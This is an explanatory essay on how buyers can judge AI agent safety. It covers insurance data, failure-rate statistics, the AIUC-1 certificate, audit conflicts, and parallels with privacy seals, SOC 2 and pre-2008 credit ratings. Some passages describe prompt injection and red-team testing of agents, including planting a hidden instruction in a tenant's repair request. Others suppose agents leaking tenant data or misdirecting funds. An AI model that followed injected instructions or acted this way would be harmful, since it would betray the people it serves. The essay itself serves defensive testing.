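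A general-purpose AI agent has no unit of exposure comparable to the mile. It may draft an email in one step and delete a database in the next. An insurer could count actions, but a million harmless drafts are poor evidence of how the agent handles deletions. The losses agents cause are also more varied than those from car crashes, so it is harder to learn about one kind from another.

Almost every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so Swiss Re's human baseline includes many people who would not otherwise have bought it. Cover for AI agents is mostly voluntary. If careful companies are the most likely to buy it, insurers' records will make agents look safer than they are. Adverse selection, in which riskier companies buy more cover, could instead make them look more dangerous. Outsiders who see only the claims can't tell which has happened.

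People whose cars have been hit usually know it, know who hit them, and have a reason to claim. But if the property firm's agent tells a tenant the wrong notice period, the tenant may pay an extra month's rent, never find out, and so never make a claim. Fewer claims could then mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes are harder to notice.

Finally, people drive on the same streets as Waymo's cars, which provides a human baseline, though it needs adjusting for a fair comparison. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Its cities get little snow, so the results do not cover winter driving in places like Boston.

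If the property firm had kept good records of the mistakes its employees made on night calls, it could use them as a rough baseline for its agent. Because the agent does one kind of work many times, the firm might even learn more from those records and regular checks on the agent's calls than from an insurer's claims. For a general-purpose agent that does thousands of different jobs, including some that no employee ever did, there may be no human record to compare it with.

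### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Even with all of these advantages, it takes an enormous amount of driving to learn much about rare disasters. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

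By the rule of three, if a driverless fleet travels n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. The human rate is roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American average, so the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate than that. To show with the same confidence that its rate is at most half the human rate, it would need about 550 million miles without a death. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles to rule out a rate above the human one.

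A lower injury rate is much easier to show. Swiss Re's figures imply about one injury claim per million miles of human driving, so a fleet needs to drive only about 3 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet had already done so in its first claims study.

A fleet can also be much safer than human drivers and still fail the test for deaths. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so failing the test is weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

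Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the required distance and growing fast. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million. But the rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. It groups them with serious injuries because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

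The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it is not conclusive, because a machine's rarest failures may have different causes from its ordinary ones. The rule of three also assumes that deaths are independent of one another, and a faulty update could affect every car at once.

The rule also assumes a constant death rate, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new places. Waymo, which has one of the best safety records in the industry, combines the records of different software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. It uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests of the new version, rather than the combined record to decide whether that version is safe enough to release.

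The same arithmetic applies to the property firm's agent. Suppose the vendor claims that the agent makes a disastrous mistake, such as sending all the firm's money to a fraudster, less than once in 10 million calls. To support that claim at 95% confidence, the vendor would need 30 million calls without a disaster. At 100 calls a night, the property firm would need more than 800 years to reach that number. A vendor with 1,000 customers of that size could reach it in 300 nights, provided it learned of every disaster and did not change the underlying model in the meantime.

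## What an insurer's certificate tells a buyer

Vendors mostly keep their premiums private but put their certificates on their websites. A company that passes AIUC-1 receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website footer or sales material, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells customer-service agents and holds the certificate itself. A buyer like the property firm will usually see the badge first and may never ask for the report, which contains most of the useful information.

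### How a company earns AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, with advice from a consortium that KPMG (2026) describes as more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard had 51 requirements in August 2026. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the count changes.

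The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which accredited firm will audit it. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, describes the remaining steps. AIUC's staff help the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then attacks the agent to test for false statements, data leaks, unsafe tool use, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. If it does, AIUC issues the certificate. A company that already has good AI governance may finish the process in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

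Accounts of the auditor's job differ a little. Sensiba says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers only an audit of "operational controls", meaning governance, policies and processes. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the auditor also runs the attacks, but Schellman, which does these audits, says AIUC runs the attacks.

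A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. A vendor that fails a quarterly test may lose its certificate, but Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published how long a vendor gets to fix the problem.

ElevenLabs was the first certified company. Others include the automation company UiPath, Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding-agent companies Cursor and Lovable. KPMG followed in August 2026 with an internal tool, aIQ Capture. In November the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first platform of its kind to pass (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The number of auditors is growing too. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November.

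AIUC also designs and sells the insurance. At its 2025 launch, AIUC claimed that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from the agent's false statements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

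A certified agent may not come with an insurance policy. Stan writes that certification and liability cover "arrive together" and that Lloyd's of London insures customers who use a certified agent. But Mindgard says the insurance is a separate product that a company may buy after it passes, and KPMG announced its certificate without mentioning a policy. The property firm should ask to see the policy itself.

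AIUC probably carries little of the loss itself, though its commission may rise if claims are low. Mindgard, relying on media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer and works like a managing general agent, with Beazley as one of the insurers behind its policies. Stan argues that insurance makes the standard more credible because someone "has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail", but the insurer behind the policy would lose most of that money, not the company that ran the tests.

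### Zeltser's three concerns

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises three concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

The vendor's choice of scope limits what an AIUC-1 certificate tells a buyer. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. A vendor could certify a phone agent that can only read lease records, then sell a property firm a version that can also send refunds. The vendor could call both versions "our agent" in a sales meeting, even though AIUC had tested attacks only on the version that can't send refunds.

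The way others display the certificate makes this worse. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop AIUC-1, began letting certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. According to its announcement, buyers can use the mark to identify "providers" with safe, secure and reliable agents. But AIUC tests individual agents, and a provider may sell several. Someone who sees the mark beside a company's name could reasonably think it covers everything the company sells.

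Zeltser also worries that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of security report. UiPath is a mild example, having picked Schellman partly because of their long-standing relationship and the firm's knowledge of its systems. That knowledge can help an auditor find problems faster, but an auditor also has more to lose by failing a long-standing client. The division of labour between the auditor and AIUC limits the damage, because a lenient auditor can approve a weak policy document but cannot change the attack results that AIUC has recorded.

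Zeltser's most serious concern is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the issuer-pays model in credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too.

According to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC also helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests them. Schellman, by contrast, stresses that it never acts as a consultant to the companies it assesses. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred auditors of listed companies from much consulting work for the companies they audit.

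Helping vendors fix problems is good for safety, but it can make the certificate less informative. If AIUC finds that a trick makes an agent reveal a tenant's address, the vendor can cut off the agent's access to addresses, which stops every attack of that kind. The vendor can instead add a filter that catches the trick's exact wording, and the agent may pass the next test with either fix.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence, even if nobody does anything wrong. In the earlier example, 90% of the 50 safe agents and 30% of the 50 unsafe ones passed, so a certified agent had a 75% chance of being safe. If every vendor gets three tries and the results are independent, nearly all the safe agents pass at least once, but so do about 33 of the unsafe ones, and a certified agent's chance of being safe falls to 60%. A buyer should ask how many rounds the vendor needed and what it changed between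 them.

AIUC-1 would be more credible with outside oversight. Zeltser points out that ISO 42001, a certificate for a company's AI management, relies on accredited certification bodies, and that the AICPA, the American accountants' association, governs SOC 2. But AIUC-1's authority comes from AIUC alone. This may be starting to change. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026) that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partnership would meet part of Zeltser's objection if the AICPA can discipline firms that do poor AIUC-1 audits. If the AICPA has contributed only its name, buyers will trust the certificate more without better reason to.

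### What thousands of attacks can show

Vendors often advertise the number of tests. ElevenLabs gives 5,835, KPMG gives "more than 900", and Mindgard says AIUC's library has over 5,000 attack scenarios. These numbers look like a lot of evidence, and a buyer might infer that ElevenLabs's agent faced a test six times as hard as KPMG's.

If an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of the calls it will handle, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about one in 1,945 calls. At 100 calls a night, the property firm could still see a failure every 19 nights. If the agent had passed 900 tests instead, the bound would be one in 300 calls, or a failure every three nights.

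But the tests are not a random sample. Most are attacks, which are harder than an ordinary tenant's call about a leaking tap, so the agent might do better in practice than these bounds suggest. However, Mindgard explains that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same kinds of attack, such as the same injection in another language. If the tests were 100 variations on each of 50 attacks, and an agent's defence against an attack worked on all its variations or none, they would count as only 50 independent tests. The upper bound would then be 6%, and it would apply to new kinds of attack rather than to tenants' calls.

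Buyers also need to know what counted as a failure. KPMG says its testing found no "critical or major vulnerabilities", according to CFO Dive. The testing may still have found minor ones, and a flaw that is minor in KPMG's internal tool might matter a good deal to a tenant.

The worst failures may get the least testing. CompliancePoint lists two of the requirements on effects on society, which require the vendor to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse of the AI for cyberattacks and for catastrophic harm. Zeltser warns that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Mindgard says that the safety section requires adversarial testing, but Zeltser and Mindgard can both be right if some requirements in that section call for testing and others only for documents. A certificate may therefore rest on thousands of attempts to make an agent say something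 false, but only on a policy document for catastrophic harm, which could bankrupt everyone involved.

This hardly matters for a phone agent that books repairs, since nobody is likely to cause a catastrophe with it. It matters much more for a coding agent with access to a company's servers, but the badge looks the same on both.

### When insurance separates good providers from bad ones

If insurance costs bad providers more than good ones, it could make a certificate more informative than the tests alone. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) works out when this would happen. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Bauer works at a compliance firm, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and such firms benefit if insurers do more auditing.

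Some professional firms, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, use AI and rely on their staff to catch its errors. Clients cannot tell a firm whose staff still check carefully from one whose staff have lost the skill, because the AI makes both firms' reports read well. A careful firm can try to show that it is careful by promising to pay damages whenever an error gets through. It expects to pay less often than a careless firm would, so the promise costs it less. But a careless firm might make the same promise if looking careful brings in enough business.

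The promise separates careful firms from careless ones only if the reward for looking careful is large enough to attract the careful firm and too small to attract the careless one. The more the cost of the promise differs between the two firms, the wider the range of rewards that will work.

Insurance lets a firm promise more, but it can also hide the difference between a careful firm and a careless one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the same for the share of the risk it takes on, so the careless firm pays more only on the share it keeps.

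In Bauer's model, W is the firm's own capital and K is the most the insurer can pay. The insurer's audit reveals which kind of firm it is dealing with with probability q, and k is the insurer's charge on top of expected claims, as in the premium formula earlier. Let D be the size of the promise and r the share of it that the firm bears. The amount of the promise that separates careful firms from careless ones is

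D × [r + (1 + k)(1 − r)q].

The r is there because a careless firm pays its own share of the damages more often. The other term is there because, when an audit catches a careless firm, its premium rises to match its true risk. The firm must be able to pay its share, so rD cannot exceed W, and (1 − r)D cannot exceed K. The best arrangement uses all the money on both sides, with D = W + K and r = W/(W + K). Substituting these gives the maximum:

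W + (1 + k)qK.

The table shows the result in millions of dollars for a firm with W = 1 and an insurer with k = 0.2.

| Insurer's capacity (K) | Chance that the audit reveals quality (q) | Total promise | Amount that separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 101 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 13 |

If the insurer never looks, ten times as much insurance does nothing to help clients tell the firms apart. The firm can make a much bigger promise, but it bears a proportionally smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel exactly. An insurer with $10 million that audits well half the time is worth seven times as much to clients as one with $100 million that does not audit. (The last figure exceeds the total promise because the insurer adds its 20% charge to the careless firm's extra claims as well.)

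In Bauer's illustration, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs. Careful staff catch about 84% of the failures and careless staff about 17%, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that staff miss. The range of rewards for which the certificate works is then about $100,000 wide when q is 0 and about $700,000 wide when q is 0.5.

Class rating also makes careful firms pay for careless firms' claims. In the illustration, a careful firm keeps 49% of the benefit of certifying when the insurer never audits and 97% when it always does.

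Bauer also finds that an insurer acting alone would not audit at all. Audits cost money, and they would end the overcharge that class rating lets the insurer collect from careful firms. This result leaves out competition. A rival that could examine applicants cheaply would win the careful firms, as with the firms that had expected claims of $4,000 and $16,000. AIUC-1 avoids the problem by having vendors pay for the audit, which they do because the certificate helps them sell. Bauer recommends something similar, a policy whose level of checking is public and has its own price. The drawback, as Zeltser pointed out, is that the party paying for the checking wants to pass.

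Several of Bauer's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. Bauer's model treats the AI's failures as independent from one job to the next, but agents built on the same underlying model can fail together. It also assumes that a firm knows whether it is careful. A vendor may not know how its agent behaves in situations that have never come up, and a vendor that wrongly believes its agent is good will still make the promise. A vendor can also replace an agent's underlying model overnight and make last week's audit obsolete, whereas the skill of a firm's staff changes over months.

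In the model, anything an audit reveals is correct. But Bauer warns that an insurer will have the same blind spots as its customer's product if its audit tools run on the same AI models. This is a real risk for AI agents, because AI can generate attacks far faster than people can.

The biggest mismatch may be timing. Bauer's insurer accepts every applicant, and its audit affects only the price, whereas AIUC tests agents before certifying them and can turn bad ones away. Bauer does consider insurers that screen applicants, but does not show that a high limit from such an insurer would separate good providers from bad ones. AIUC's figures therefore can't simply be put into the formula to work out how much to trust a certificate. The model also excludes losses greater than W + K, because neither kind of firm could pay them.

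One part of the result should still hold for agents, because it does not depend on anything about human staff. If an insurer has not examined the agent, its coverage can pay claims but doesn't help a buyer tell a good agent from a bad one. A $50 million limit is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the buyer also knows what the insurer examined. Bauer adds that the more clients learn about the audit itself, the less they need the promise as a clue, so the property firm can ask for the audit report.

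### What people read into a seal

Most of the evidence on how buyers use AIUC-1 comes from people who sell it or write about it. According to TBPN Digest, Kvist presents the standard as a way for companies' risk managers to make "go-no-go" decisions about agents. Stan says Lovable's certificate is aimed at procurement teams, and Zeltser thinks a vendor's clearest reason to seek one would be that buyers ask for it. Older seals have a longer record, which is discouraging.

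In the early 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman 2011) compared certified sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and gave them email addresses to see how much spam followed. By this measure, the certified sites were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones (about 5.4% compared with 2.5%).

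Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. A seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more strictly, did not have this problem.

His measure differed slightly from what TRUSTe certified, because a site could follow its stated privacy policy and still bundle unwanted software with its downloads. But many visitors would not have known the difference. Joseph Turow found in *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003) that 57% of American adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information with others.

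AIUC-1 involves much more testing than TRUSTe's seal did, so it should attract fewer bad applicants and reject more of them. A stricter certificate can withstand more adverse selection. If 90% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe ones pass, vendors of unsafe agents would have to be three times as likely to apply as vendors of safe ones before certified agents were no more likely to be safe than uncertified ones. If 80% of unsafe agents pass, they would have to be only 12.5% more likely to apply. Adverse selection will get worse if large buyers begin to require the certificate, since vendors with weak products and no reputation will then need it most.

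A promise to retest helps buyers only if the certifier keeps it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. For years, visitors to the affected sites could not tell that the seal was out of date.

SOC 2 is a closer comparison, since Zeltser says AIUC-1 positions itself as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other areas such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. As with AIUC-1, the company describes its own system and chooses the auditor. The report can list exceptions, meaning controls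 that failed the auditor's tests, but a buyer who only checks that a report exists will miss them.

LastPass, a password manager, had a SOC 2 report when attackers copied backups of its customers' password vaults in 2022. According to the company, the attackers used a flaw in media software to plant a keylogger on the home computer of one of only four engineers with access to the keys they needed. The breach does not prove that the auditor did a bad job, because a SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company's described controls exist and work, not whether a determined attacker could get around them. Customers who took the report to mean that LastPass was hard to break into were assuming something the auditor had not tested.

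AIUC-1 is better than SOC 2 in this respect because someone attacks the agent to test it. The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### What the buyer still has to test

An AIUC-1 certificate is still useful to the property firm because it shows that someone other than the vendor tested an agent by attacking it, that an auditor looked at how the vendor runs it, and that the vendor was willing to pay for both. A vendor that has done none of this may be just as safe, but the firm would have to do all the checking itself.

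To learn more than that, the firm needs the report. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious if the report describes its scope only as "the agent". He also tells them to look at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, ask for the latest quarterly results, and check whether the vendor holds ISO 42001, which covers the company's management of AI and not the agent's behaviour. The firm might also ask what the vendor has changed since the last test, because the old results are much weaker evidence if the underlying model has changed.

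Even a perfect report cannot cover what the firm adds, such as its leases, repair system and refund rules, because AIUC has never seen them. An agent that resists every attack in the library may still misread a clause about notice periods that AIUC had no chance to test.

The firm can test this fairly cheaply by removing tenants' personal details from 300 recorded night calls and replaying them to the agent in a copy of its systems where no refund is real. An employee who knows the leases would mark the answers. If there are no serious mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes is 1%, which at 100 calls a night could still mean one every night. With 3,000 calls and no serious mistakes, the bound falls to 0.1%, or one every ten nights. The firm could reach 3,000 calls quickly by having another AI model play the tenants, though this should be a different model from the one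 behind the agent, for the reason Bauer gives.

The firm should also try to trick the agent. An employee could pose as a tenant and claim that the manager has already approved a refund, or hide an instruction in a repair request and see whether the agent follows it. AIUC probably tried similar tricks, but not with the permissions this firm gives the agent.

None of these tests would find a mistake that happens once in a million calls. To guard against mistakes that rare, the firm is better off limiting what the agent can do. If its payment system blocks refunds above $100 a call and $1,000 a night, whatever the agent requests, the firm knows the most it can lose to bad refunds in a night.

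## How credit ratings came to stand for safety before 2008

Zeltser's comparison of AIUC-1 with credit ratings is a serious criticism, because investors and regulators trusted ratings for decades before investors lost enormous sums on mortgage securities that the agencies had graded AAA. Whether AI certificates could fail in the same way depends on why those ratings failed. The usual explanation is that sellers paid for the grades, but American law also contributed. By 2008 it had favored highly rated bonds for more than 70 years, so many investors needed bonds with high ratings whether or not they believed the ratings.

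### How ratings became part of the law

John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909. For two decades a grade was only an opinion that banks could ignore. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy dates the first formal rule based on ratings to 1931. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, ruled that a bank could keep a bond rated BBB or better on its books at the price it had paid, but had to write down bonds with lower grades. A bank that had paid $1,000 for a bond now worth $700 could still report $1,000 if the grade was high enough.

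In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred national banks from buying bonds that were mainly speculative, a term he took from "recognized rating manuals". The ban covered more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues. Bankers protested that the ruling would give banks a false sense of security, because the agencies based their grades on past performance. The Comptroller replied that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments and that he did not intend to hand that responsibility to the rating services.

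Gilbert Harold, who studied bond ratings in the 1930s, wrote that dealers could almost never sell a bank a bond rated below BBB. The agencies had previously rated bonds after they went on sale, but borrowers now had a reason to get the rating first, and they began to do so.

The next big step was the capital rule for securities dealers that the SEC proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975. Dealers must hold a cushion of capital, which they calculate after deducting a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of each security they own. A dealer with $100 million of bonds can count $98 million if the haircut is 2%, but only $85 million if it is 15%. The SEC allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with high grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, but did not define the term in the rule. According to Partnoy, this effectively froze the list at the agencies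 the SEC already accepted and made it very hard for new ones to enter.

Other rules followed. SEC rules generally let money-market funds, which hold savers' cash in short-term debt, buy rated debt only if it had one of the two highest short-term grades. The dealers' trade association objected in 1990 that the agencies had not designed their categories as regulatory tools and sometimes changed their criteria. A 1984 law on mortgage securities required one of the top two grades from at least one NRSRO. The SEC also exempted NRSROs from the liability that other experts face for statements in a securities offering. By 1999 Partnoy had found more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in securities regulations and related documents alone.

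Basel II, an agreement that bank supervisors from the largest economies published in 2004, made ratings part of the international rules on bank capital. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that the Basel rules required banks to hold only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. A bank with enough spare capital to hold $100 million of ordinary investment-grade bonds could therefore hold $200 million of AAA securities instead. Most American banks had not moved to Basel II when the crisis began, but in 2001 American regulators had adopted a similar ratings-based rule for securities built from loans.

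### Why an inaccurate rating could keep its value

Partnoy uses the term "regulatory licence" for the value a rating has because rules grant privileges to whoever holds it, whether or not the rating is accurate.

He explains it with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay attention to its grades only while they are accurate, so a careless grader loses its business. Then the government allows shops to sell only Grade A meat and approves a few companies to award the grade. The company can now give Grade A to meat full of fat and filler, and sellers will keep paying because they cannot sell without the grade. It now has to protect its reputation with the government department that approves it instead of with shoppers.

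Suppose a bond rating costs a borrower $300,000. It saves the borrower $400,000 in interest because investors trust it, and another $500,000 because rules allow banks and money-market funds to buy bonds with that rating. If investors stop trusting the rating, the first saving disappears, but the borrower still saves a net $200,000 by paying for it. Without the rules, the borrower would stop paying, and the rating agency would have to improve or close.

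A licence removes one of the penalties for carelessness, though an agency might still do good work out of pride or fear of its regulator. Partnoy thought the agencies' work had deteriorated since the 1970s, and pointed, among other things, to downgrades that came months after market prices had fallen. He also cited Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, who complained in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings had become a "chronic sickness" in the business. McGuire was criticising rules that protected his own employer from competition, which makes his complaint more believable, though Partnoy suspected that Moody's also feared further regulation and expected to do well without the rules.

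Moody's grades did put bonds in roughly the right order of risk, including after the rules of the 1930s. An older study that Partnoy cites found that 10% of debt with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of debt graded just below investment grade. Partnoy replies that agencies look more accurate than they are if they correct their grades after bad news is already public.

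Partnoy's article also describes a more encouraging precedent for AI insurers. In 1901 a group of insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical appliances and other products. By the 1920s consumers relied on its labels, which Partnoy considers credible because UL was non-profit, favoured no manufacturer and had no support from regulation. Later the federal workplace-safety agency named UL as an authorised tester, which gave it something like a regulatory licence. Yet UL's labels never collapsed as mortgage ratings did, so legal recognition alone does not make a certificate unreliable. It probably helped that UL could test products directly, while the agencies that rated mortgage securities had to predict whether millions of people would stop paying at the same time.

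### How pooling and layering made AAA securities out of risky loans

Banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold securities that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. They divided each pool into layers, called tranches. The lowest layer took the first losses, the next layer took losses once the lowest had nothing left, and the top layer lost money only after all the others. A structured-finance rating is an agency's grade for one of these layers.

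Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two loans. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The bank pools them and sells two layers that each promise $1. The junior layer pays nothing if either loan defaults, and the senior layer pays nothing only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky loans. If the two loans always default together, the chance is 10%, and the senior layer is no safer than either loan.

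Between these extremes, the senior layer's risk depends on the correlation between the defaults, written ρ. The chance that both loans default is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the senior layer loses | Chance that the junior layer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances add up to 20% in every row. Layering never reduces the expected loss on the pool. It only determines who bears it, and a higher correlation moves the loss from the junior investor to the senior one. An agency can ignore correlation when it grades a single company's bonds, but its grade for a senior layer depends mostly on its own estimate of correlation.

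Layering also magnifies mistakes in estimating the risk of each loan. In a pool of two loans, the senior layer loses only if both default. If the agency puts each loan's chance of default at 10% but it is really 20%, and defaults are independent, the senior layer's risk is 4% instead of 1%, or four times what the agency thought. In a pool of three loans, the same mistake would make the layer that loses only if all three default eight times as risky.

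Junior layers were hard to sell, so banks pooled them and divided the pools into new layers. In the two-loan case, a junior layer has a 19% chance of loss. If a bank combines the junior layers from two separate pools, a new senior layer that loses only when both of them do has a 3.6% chance of loss, provided that all the loans default independently. If each loan's real chance of default is 20% rather than 10%, the new senior layer's chance of loss is 13%.

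The best-known product of this kind was the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Many CDOs were built from the lower layers of mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for those layers. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

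To see how fragile these products were, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each, giving every bond a 5% chance of default over five years. The top layer of each pool, which lost money only after the pool had lost 12% of its value, received an AAA rating. The middle layer, which took losses between 6% and 12%, received the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle layers, cut the new pool at the same points, and found that its middle layer also qualified for AAA. The table shows how the ratings change, ignoring pluses and minuses, if the bonds are riskier than the modeller assumed.

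| Each bond's chance of default | Top layer of an original pool | Middle layer of the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| 10% | A | Below the whole scale |
| 12.5% | BBB | Below the whole scale |

If the bonds' default probability rose from 5% to 7.5%, their rating would barely change. Investors saw the same AAA rating on the original top layer and the repackaged layer, but at a default probability of 10%, the repackaged layer would lose half of its expected payoff, while the original top layer would lose about 0.01%.

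Coval and colleagues raise another problem, which even a perfect estimate would not have solved. A rating reflects how likely a loss is, or how large, but not whether it will come in a good or bad economy. A company can go bankrupt in a good year because of a bad product or a dishonest manager. A large pool of debts averages out that kind of bad luck, so its top layer fails mainly when the whole economy does, which is when investors can least afford the loss. A corporate bond and a CDO layer could therefore deserve the same grade even though the CDO layer's losses would be more concentrated in downturns.

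By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the United States had the top grade, AAA. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. This difference might have made investors suspicious, but they would also have expected it if layering worked.

### How many of the AAA ratings failed

From 2000 through 2007, Moody's gave its AAA grade to 42,625 residential mortgage securities, according to *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*, from a Commission hearing in June 2010 (Angelides, 2010). (*Remarks by Phil Angelides*, on the Commission's final report, gives the number as "nearly 45,000".) In 2006 alone, Moody's graded 9,029 of them AAA, or more than 30 every working day. At the time of the hearing, only four American companies had an AAA rating from Moody's.

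The AAA mortgage securities of 2006 were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them by value, or about $720 billion.

The 83% includes securities that fell a single step as well as those that fell to junk. Downgraded securities do not always default, and some holders eventually got all their money back. But many of the cuts were drastic. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that started at AAA. CDOs made from mortgage securities did especially badly. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA layers of such CDOs in 2007, and the agencies cut 27 of them to junk, according to Coval and colleagues.

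### Did sellers buy the grades?

The simplest explanation is that agencies gave sellers the high ratings they wanted because the sellers were paying them. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products, more than the 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a ratings team there, testified that managers' evaluations depended on their market share and that they "could not turn a deal down" (ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Crisis Committee Grills Moody's on Ratings Failures*, 2010).

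But agencies also charged the companies whose ordinary bonds they rated, and corporate ratings did not collapse on anything like the same scale. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be much worse in structured finance, since an agency had its reputation to protect in both businesses. Judging from the way the deals worked, I think the committee missed how much more control the seller of a structured security had than a company issuing ordinary bonds.

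A bank could resize the layers of a CDO until they got the ratings it wanted, whereas a company cannot easily redesign itself to get a better rating. The agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank often knew the likely rating before it asked for one. If the bank and the agency disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

This freedom to choose can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how in a 2009 model of ratings shopping. Suppose 70% of a CDO deserves AAA, and each of two agencies is equally likely to estimate 65% or 75%. If the bank asks both and publishes the higher estimate, it gets 75% three times out of four, and the published figure averages 72.5%. For a more complicated CDO, the estimates might be 55% or 85%, and the average rises to 77.5%. The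 bias grows as products become harder to rate, which fits the timing of the failure, since securities became much more complicated in the years before 2008.

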